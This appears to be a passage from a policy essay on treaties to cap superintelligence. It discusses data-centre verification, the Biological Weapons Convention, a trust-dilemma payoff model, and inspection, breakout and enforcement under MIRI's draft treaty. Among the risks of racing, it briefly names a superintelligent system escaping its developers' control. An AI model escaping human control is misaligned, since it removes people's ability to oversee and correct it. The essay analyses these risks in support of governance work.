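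Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this to superintelligence and reach a hopeful conclusion. They agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. A ban would also not disrupt the economy, because nothing in it depends on superintelligence yet. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, adds that intelligence agencies could watch for unusual electricity use and the movements of leading researchers.

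Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, though clusters of fewer than 100 would be very hard to find. But agencies could tell little about a data centre's purpose from its size, because the companies with the largest data centres use them to train models for sale and to serve customers. GPT-6 Astra, which is rated Critical for cyberattack, is a commercial model. A company could likewise come close to superintelligence while building its next product, and its data centre would look like any other large, hot building in satellite images.

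Katzke and Futerman partly allow for the difficulty of telling military from civilian work, since they would aim a treaty at all projects building frontier general-purpose systems. MIRI's draft does the same, and presumes that any unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but every frontier laboratory would have to stop training larger models, including laboratories that only wanted to sell commercial products such as coding assistants. The difficulty therefore increases the civilian loss.

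Cluster size may also become a less reliable guide. Katzke and Futerman warn in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed much less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a cluster of 100 chips could do the work of 10,000 after a little over four years. The prospect of needing less computing is the main reason MIRI would ban the research as well as the training.

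Vaynman and Volpe returned to the problem in a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its military and civilian versions are closely connected and often work identically. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks that others can check or with special hardware. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved systems and exclude other suppliers from valuable markets.

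The cartel would reduce the need to inspect permitted military AI, but it would not limit how capable AI could become. A cheating government would leave the watermark off its secret system, and an unmarked commercial model could still be used in an attack.

The special hardware could be more useful for enforcing a ceiling. With 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. A treaty could require military data centres to use slow connections, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing the software. This would work less well as models improved, because a model that can do AI research can do harm just by running.

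### A ban by purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention took the opposite approach to MIRI's draft. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban barely affected civilian biology, since a company could still grow anthrax to make a vaccine. Armies could also still study how to protect their soldiers.

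The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale. In the 1970s the Soviets set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation, as cover for work on weapons including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

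Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The country had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so Coe and Vaynman's problem can arise even when a government has no banned weapon to hide.

An AI treaty that banned only military superintelligence would have the same weakness, because military work could be hidden in commercial laboratories. But the Soviet programme did not enable the Soviet Union to defeat the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons could deter an attack. If nuclear deterrence would also survive superintelligence, as Fearon expects, some cheating on a cap could be tolerable. If it would not, even one superintelligence built in secret might be too dangerous.

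| Agreement | What it limits | Civilian loss | Checks on armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Almost none | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Superintelligence, which it does not define | Whatever superintelligence would bring | Not mentioned |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | Most general-purpose models stronger than those in use when it starts | American and Chinese inspectors, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
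| AI cartel, 2025 | Military systems without agreed markings | Small | Members look for the markings |

### How much trust a treaty needs

The more two governments expect to gain from a ceiling, the less certain each needs to be that the other is keeping it. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals face a "trust dilemma", which is the same situation as the coordination game in the RAND model. In their example, two countries get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

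They place so little value on racing alone because they expect a rival to attack the project before it succeeds, the winner to lose control of its system, or the few people in charge of it to escape the control of Congress and the courts. They point out that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should fear all three outcomes more. A system that could defeat any army would be the most dangerous to lose control of. This is a strong reply to people who want to race, because it starts from their own assumption.

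The payoffs themselves are only illustrative, and military value could change them a great deal.

| Racing alone is worth | Being left behind is worth | Trust a country needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |
| 9 | −20 | 95% |

If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. A leader who expected to control the technology and thought losing meant being at Beijing's mercy might choose something like the last row. Inspectors would struggle to provide that much certainty about another country's military sites.

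Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would choose to build superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards these outcomes as equally bad. To change that decision, a treaty would have to cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

Opponents of restraint often object that it would hand China the lead, which is a good objection to the United States pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused American industry in about six months, which fits AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability. After that, Chinese companies would pull ahead. The objection is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, though Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks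 of such a treaty. A treaty between only those two countries might hold for just a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Mazarr proposes mutual restraint without a cap on AI. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, would cooperate against dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and would avoid using new abilities to dominate others. Both would keep developing AI, and he insists the United States must not let a rival gain a significant lead. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat.

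If Mazarr is right, the military advantage at stake is small at any given time, and the two countries could keep the civilian benefits that a ceiling would take away. But his plan does little about the risk that a reckless developer loses control of its AI. It would also conflict with a later treaty like MIRI's draft, which forbids concealment and would gather chips into declared sites. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure to protect it from attack, and if a government did this for several years, its compliance with a treaty would be much harder to check.

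### Inspectors, reserves and enforcement

A cap on superintelligence would need some inspection even if the technology had no military value, because a careless laboratory in one country could endanger everyone. Its military value makes the inspection far more intrusive. Governments mostly report their own figures under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because refrigerants offer little military advantage. MIRI's draft treaty would have foreign inspectors watch data centres, interview researchers and check whether people who once worked on frontier AI had changed jobs.

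States would also have to prepare for breakout. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours and, assuming fast connections between the chips, finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. A country that kept such a centre to serve customers could therefore use it to break the treaty. Scher and colleagues think that scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but it would also end the civilian services that use the chips. They chose to keep the chips and let the council cap the production of new ones.

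Each government would want to be able to restart AI development in case its rival cheated. When the United States agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for safeguards, including the ability to resume such tests quickly. For AI, this would mean paying for idle chips and skilled staff. MIRI's draft would make this difficult because it bans the research that would keep the staff's skills up to date. A team waiting to restart would also look very much like a secret project.

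Enforcement would be hardest against the strongest countries. Under MIRI's draft, members should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency. They may then sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres, and the other members should not treat this as aggression. These threats would be more credible against a small country outside the treaty than against a nuclear power. Punishment would also come too late if the violator had already built a superintelligence that could protect it. Katzke and Futerman think little enforcement would be needed, because no rational state would want to restart the race. That follows from the payoffs they assume, but a government in the last row of the table would have good reason to doubt it.

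Under the draft, a country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The United States gave six months' notice when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it gave up nothing. An army that relied on those chips for intelligence and targeting would be reluctant to promise to give them up during a crisis serious enough to make its government leave the treaty.
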